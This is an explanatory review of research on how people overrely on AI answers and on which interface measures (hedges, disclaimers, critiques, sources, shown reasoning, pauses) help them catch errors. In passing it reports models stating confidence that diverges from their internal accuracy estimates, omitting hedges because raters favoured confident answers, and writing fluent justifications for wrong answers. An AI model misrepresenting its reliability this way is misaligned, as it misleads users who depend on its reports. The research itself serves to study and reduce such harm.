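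The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment were also random, yet they raised participants' accuracy. The system was wrong half the time, so a random hedge was as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, and people who doubted a right answer could still find it by searching. The same hedges on a system that is right 95% of the time might well do more harm than good.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

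If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure calibration error by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 percentage points.

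Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time and attach "80% sure" to every answer.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023 rarely indicated how certain they were unless asked to. When they did express high certainty, 47% of the answers were wrong. Leaving out uncertainty mattered because users took plain statements as confident ones. In a small test with 25 participants, people relied on the model nearly 90% of the time after phrases of certainty, and nearly as often after a bare "The answer is...". After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of hedging partly to training on human ratings, because raters preferred answers without hedges.

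More recent work suggests that models contain better information about their accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models only for answers, not for their confidence, then trained a simple linear predictor on their activations, the numbers a model computes internally. The predictor could estimate how often a model would get a question right over repeated attempts. Stated confidence lay in a nearly perpendicular direction in the same activations, so it varied largely independently of the accuracy estimate. By adjusting the activations, the researchers brought stated confidence closer to accuracy. Developers with access to a model's internals may therefore be able to build a better signal than the model's stated confidence, though most teams that rent a model from another company can't do this.

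The meaning of a hedge phrase also changes with the task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each question repeatedly and counted how often the new responses contradicted the original sentence. From this they computed the average consistency for each phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, this average differed from the consistency of individual sentences by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the task stayed the same, and by 0.26 when it changed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. A user who has learned how reliable "probably" is in answers about history may therefore misread it in answers about medicine. A model can also be consistently wrong. The small model in Tran's experiment repeated its wrong answers, so this method would have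 rated it as highly confident.

A model can decline to answer instead of hedging, which leaves the user with no wrong answer to accept. But a model that seldom guesses doesn't necessarily give fewer wrong answers, because models differ in how many questions they can answer correctly. Suppose one model can answer 95 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other five, which makes three wrong answers. A model that can answer only 20 and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 80 also gives about three wrong answers, and it leaves 77 questions unanswered.

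### Three warnings compared

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 participants. People answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. As in Schemmer and colleagues' study, they answered both before and after seeing advice, which came from GPT-4o and was bad half the time. Some participants saw the advice unaltered. Others saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, with highlights on tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability, or with the answer only implied, so that they had to work it out from the argument.

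The table shows the results for the LSAT questions, again leaving out cases where a person's first answer agreed with the advice. The last column is the rate at which people followed correct advice divided by the rate at which they followed wrong advice, so a value of 1 would mean they couldn't tell correct advice from wrong advice.

| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
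| Unaltered advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlights | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

All three interventions led people to reject more wrong advice, but with highlights and implied answers people also followed less of the correct advice, though that decline was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. That result is fragile (p = 0.04), because it was the only significant improvement in twelve such comparisons across both tasks and could easily be due to chance. No intervention improved the ratio for the jars. Highlights also did not improve people's judgement of their own decisions. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after wrong decisions than after right ones.

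Bo and colleagues' highlights had the same weakness as those in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study. In a written argument, a low generation probability can reflect unusual wording as easily as faulty logic. Bo and colleagues therefore did not test a signal that tracks errors, but their result suggests that some displays of uncertainty are no better than none. Compared with unaltered advice, highlights raised the rejection of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and lowered the acceptance of correct advice by 14 points. If those changes held for 100 disagreements in which the AI was right 80 times, people would avoid about 4 errors and lose about 11 right answers.

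Before following Passi and colleagues' advice to convey uncertainty, a team should therefore check that the answers it would mark with hedges or highlights are wrong more often than the unmarked ones, and by how much. The synthesis already includes advice to test such features with actual users, and teams should count the correct answers that people reject in those tests as well as the errors they avoid. If a team has no signal that predicts errors, a disclaimer may work as well with less effort. This counts somewhat against Vorvoreanu's criticism of the "warning sticker", although the disclaimer in the experiment was more detailed than the usual notice. It included an instruction to verify the advice and a warning that the model might not know the user's full context. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed disclaimer over time, which the experiment could not test because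 it lasted only about ten minutes.

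## Helping users check answers and making them pause

A warning that an answer may be wrong is of little use to someone who can't check the answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch. In their example, an AI has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. If it only answers yes or no, the user must solve the maze, trust the answer blindly or ignore it. If it also draws its path, the user can check in seconds whether the line crosses a wall, even if finding the path would take many minutes. If the line does cross a wall, the user still doesn't know whether the maze can be solved, because another path may work.

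Many tasks offer nothing like the path. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can list the features that influenced it most, but the list doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

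Passi and colleagues recommend verification-focused explanations, which help users judge whether an output is correct rather than understand why the model produced it. These include critiques of the answer, arguments for and against it, and background facts.

### Critiques, counterarguments and background facts

A critique points to a specific flaw, so the user has only that flaw to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3-style OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries. Paid labelers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Sometimes they also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click. With this help they listed about 50% more flaws, the figure the Microsoft synthesis reports.

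To test whether labelers listed more flaws only because they selected bad critiques, the researchers used summaries in which a writer had deliberately planted a flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers also judged about the same share of the listed flaws to be valid, 71% with help and 73% without. The critiques therefore helped people find real errors, although labelers still missed more than half of the planted ones. Most of the model's critiques concerned something the summary had left out, so critiques may help with incomplete answers as well as incorrect ones.

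The labelers' job was to look for flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how critiques affect someone who just wants to use a summary. Labelers who saw critiques also rated the model's summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Passi and colleagues treat this as a risk of under-reliance, but readers who have found more real flaws may be right to give a lower rating.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, based on ten Wikipedia passages. The model's verdict was right 78% of the time. Another group saw two arguments by the same model, one for the claim and one against it. The table shows how often people judged correctly.

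| What people saw | Claims the one-sided explanation got right | Claims it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Seeing both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points where the one-sided explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where that explanation was right. Passi and colleagues report the gain as about 20% but leave out the drop. On these figures, showing both sides raises overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was wrong 22% of the time. The synthesis does recommend two-sided explanations mainly for cases where one-sided ones are likely to be wrong, but a team can follow that advice only if it knows which cases those are.

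Two-sided explanations have this drawback because a model can generate a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. He was fifth, but the supporting argument repeated that he was third, as though Wikipedia confirmed it. People who read the Wikipedia passages did at least as well as those who saw both arguments, though the difference was not significant. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

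In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of contrast, between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably have made. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without the AI more than one-sided explanations did, and did not make their decisions less accurate. This improvement in learning doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more of the AI's errors.

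Background facts fill a gap in what the user knows. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, give the example of someone who asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a passage about the film. The answer is wrong because Vikander is Swedish, but the passage doesn't mention that. A second passage about her would let the user catch the mistake.

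In their experiment with about 100 people, such background cut agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47% and left agreement with right answers unchanged. The model was a version of BERT, a small language model that picks its answer out of a passage. It isn't generative AI as the Microsoft reports use the term, and the researchers don't expect the findings to apply directly to long, open-ended answers. They also knew in advance which passage each user needed, whereas a product would have to find it.

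Passi and colleagues misreport one result when they write that background raised users' confidence "even when the explanations are incorrect", because the background in the experiment was accurate. People became more confident in their own wrong judgements, from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale, though the result (p = 0.03) missed the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01. Another group sometimes received background that was on the topic but didn't help with the question. Such background can cause under-reliance, since people accepted only 74% of right answers on those questions, compared with 93% when the background was useful.

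### Sources that people don't open

Most chatbots that help users check answers do so by listing sources. Vorvoreanu objects that they cite these sources as a research or school paper would, which makes the answer look rigorous when it may not be. People may then see no reason to check.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. They gave 308 participants eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. The researchers generated Theta's explanations with GPT-4o and took its sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. They let participants open the links but asked them not to search on their own. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

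| What Theta provided | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. But when sources came with an explanation, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the combination of sources and an explanation is the closest to ordinary use.

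The results partly support Vorvoreanu's concern. People rated the justification for Theta's wrong answers at 3.90 out of 7 when the answers came with links and at 2.81 when the answers appeared alone. Some wrote that sources made the answers more credible. Microsoft's framework also warns that merely including sources can increase trust. Yet people with sources alone accepted fewer wrong answers, so a format can reduce overreliance even when it looks more trustworthy than it should.

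The reduction was small, perhaps because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so most people who opened them still missed the error. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees. They conclude that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also distinguish between trying to check an answer and succeeding, and the 2025 figures show that providing a link often leads to neither.

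### When experts read the citations

Sources might work better if users had to read them and knew the subject. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. After answering each question, the physician saw the answer of an AI system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answer.

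Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. By Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, they adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. Physicians with the AI did not outperform the AI alone, so the pair fails the joint-performance test of appropriate reliance despite the large gain.

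When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting passage among the citations, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who thought the citations supported its answer behaved very differently from those who did not.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
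| Physician wrong at first, AI right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always kept their own correct answer. Those who thought they saw support abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The prestige of the sources can't explain this, because the researchers had removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to establish the answer, and that physicians did not reliably distinguish relevant passages from ones that contained that evidence.

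The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions. Physicians also judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The study had no group without citations, and some of the overall gain may have come from a second look at the question. Even so, the participants were experts who had to look at every citation, which is more checking than can be expected of any product's users. Chanda and colleagues propose testing designs that show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

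### Showing the model's reasoning

Passi and colleagues also recommend explanations that show a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. They expect this to help users reason about how the model analysed the problem. The paper they cite, by Wei and colleagues (2022), is about helping models solve more problems by having them write out such steps, and isn't evidence about users.

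The advice assumes that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that a chatbot's explanations may not do this, and Theta's explanations are an example. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, they told GPT-4o that the answer was correct and asked why. These explanations resembled what the model wrote when they simply asked it the question, and participants agreed with 83% of the wrong answers that had such an explanation and no sources. One participant complained that the answers without explanations "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", apparently believing that the answers with explanations did.

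Those explanations justified an answer that the researchers had already chosen, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. Models' stated confidence differs from their internal estimates of accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about any description they generate of themselves, but this doesn't establish how faithful a chain of thought is.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to the user's decision. A worked calculation helps because the user can check each line, regardless of how the model found the result. Written reasoning can also expose contradictions. One of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3%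 when it was consistent, although only three explanations contained contradictions. The advice to show a chain of thought is therefore sound where users can check the steps, but the reason Passi and colleagues give for it is weak. A product should present the steps as work for the user to check, not as a record of how the model thinks.

### Questions, pauses and confirmation steps

Links and explanations don't help a user who accepts the answer without looking at them. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to interrupt that quick acceptance. In the synthesis's example, a model's answer includes the claim that technology stocks provide the highest returns, and the interface displays a question beside it about when they might not. The user has to think of reasons the claim could be wrong. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which such questions helped people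 spot faulty logic in claims about causes more than explanations did. Passi and colleagues give no figures for the size of the effect.

Unlike an explanation, a question doesn't give the user another fluent argument to accept, but it leaves the user with all the work. Passi and colleagues warn that questions are a burden when people are short of time, don't want to reflect or would do well enough with an explanation.

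Microsoft's framework also includes confirmation dialogues and time to think. A pause gives users a chance to form their own view before they accept the model's output, and a confirmation step makes acceptance deliberate. Microsoft notes that the risk of overreliance is higher when an AI can act without letting the user review the action. A confirmation step can prevent a mistaken payment or deletion in such cases, though users who confirm dozens of actions a day may stop reading the dialogues.

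Pauses are less useful when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose someone reads 50 answers a day, 10% of them wrong, and a ten-second pause on each answer raises the share of errors they catch by 20 percentage points. They catch one more error a day for about eight minutes of waiting. If only 1% of the answers are wrong, they wait about 83 minutes for each extra error they catch. This favours pauses before a few consequential actions over pauses on every answer.

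Friction can also make people reject more advice, whether it is good or bad. Blanchard and colleagues interpret Bo and colleagues' experiment as evidence that friction can change how much people rely on advice overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The synthesis lists self-critiques twice, as explanations and as forcing functions, and cites the 50% figure from Saunders and colleagues both times. A critique can both show users where to look and make them stop, but the experiment supports only the first function, because its labelers were already searching for flaws and didn't need to be interrupted. Passi and colleagues also caution that critiques may lead people to believe that models can judge their own accuracy, a concern that applies to either use.

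### Why not use all of them?

Passi and colleagues warn product teams against adopting every measure they list, because the added effort and friction can backfire. The experiments give this warning some support. In Si and colleagues' study, people who had both the Wikipedia passages and the model's explanation took slightly longer than those with passages alone. When the explanation was wrong, they were also right less often (43% compared with 54%), although groups of 16 are too small for this difference to be strong evidence. In the 2025 experiment with Theta, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but adding explanations undid most of that reduction.

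The authors therefore ask teams to choose among the measures and test them with actual users on relevant tasks. Microsoft's framework suggests measuring accuracy, time and satisfaction. Satisfaction can be misleading because people may be most satisfied when they have stopped looking for errors. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they also saw an explanation.

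Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure whether people relied on an answer, while few measure whether they doubted or checked it. A product team can record whether users open a source and whether they then find the error. If few users open the sources, the team can make checking quicker or prompt people to do it. If many open them and still miss the error, as most people who opened sources in the 2025 experiment seem to have done, the team needs to show them the passage that shows whether the answer is correct.
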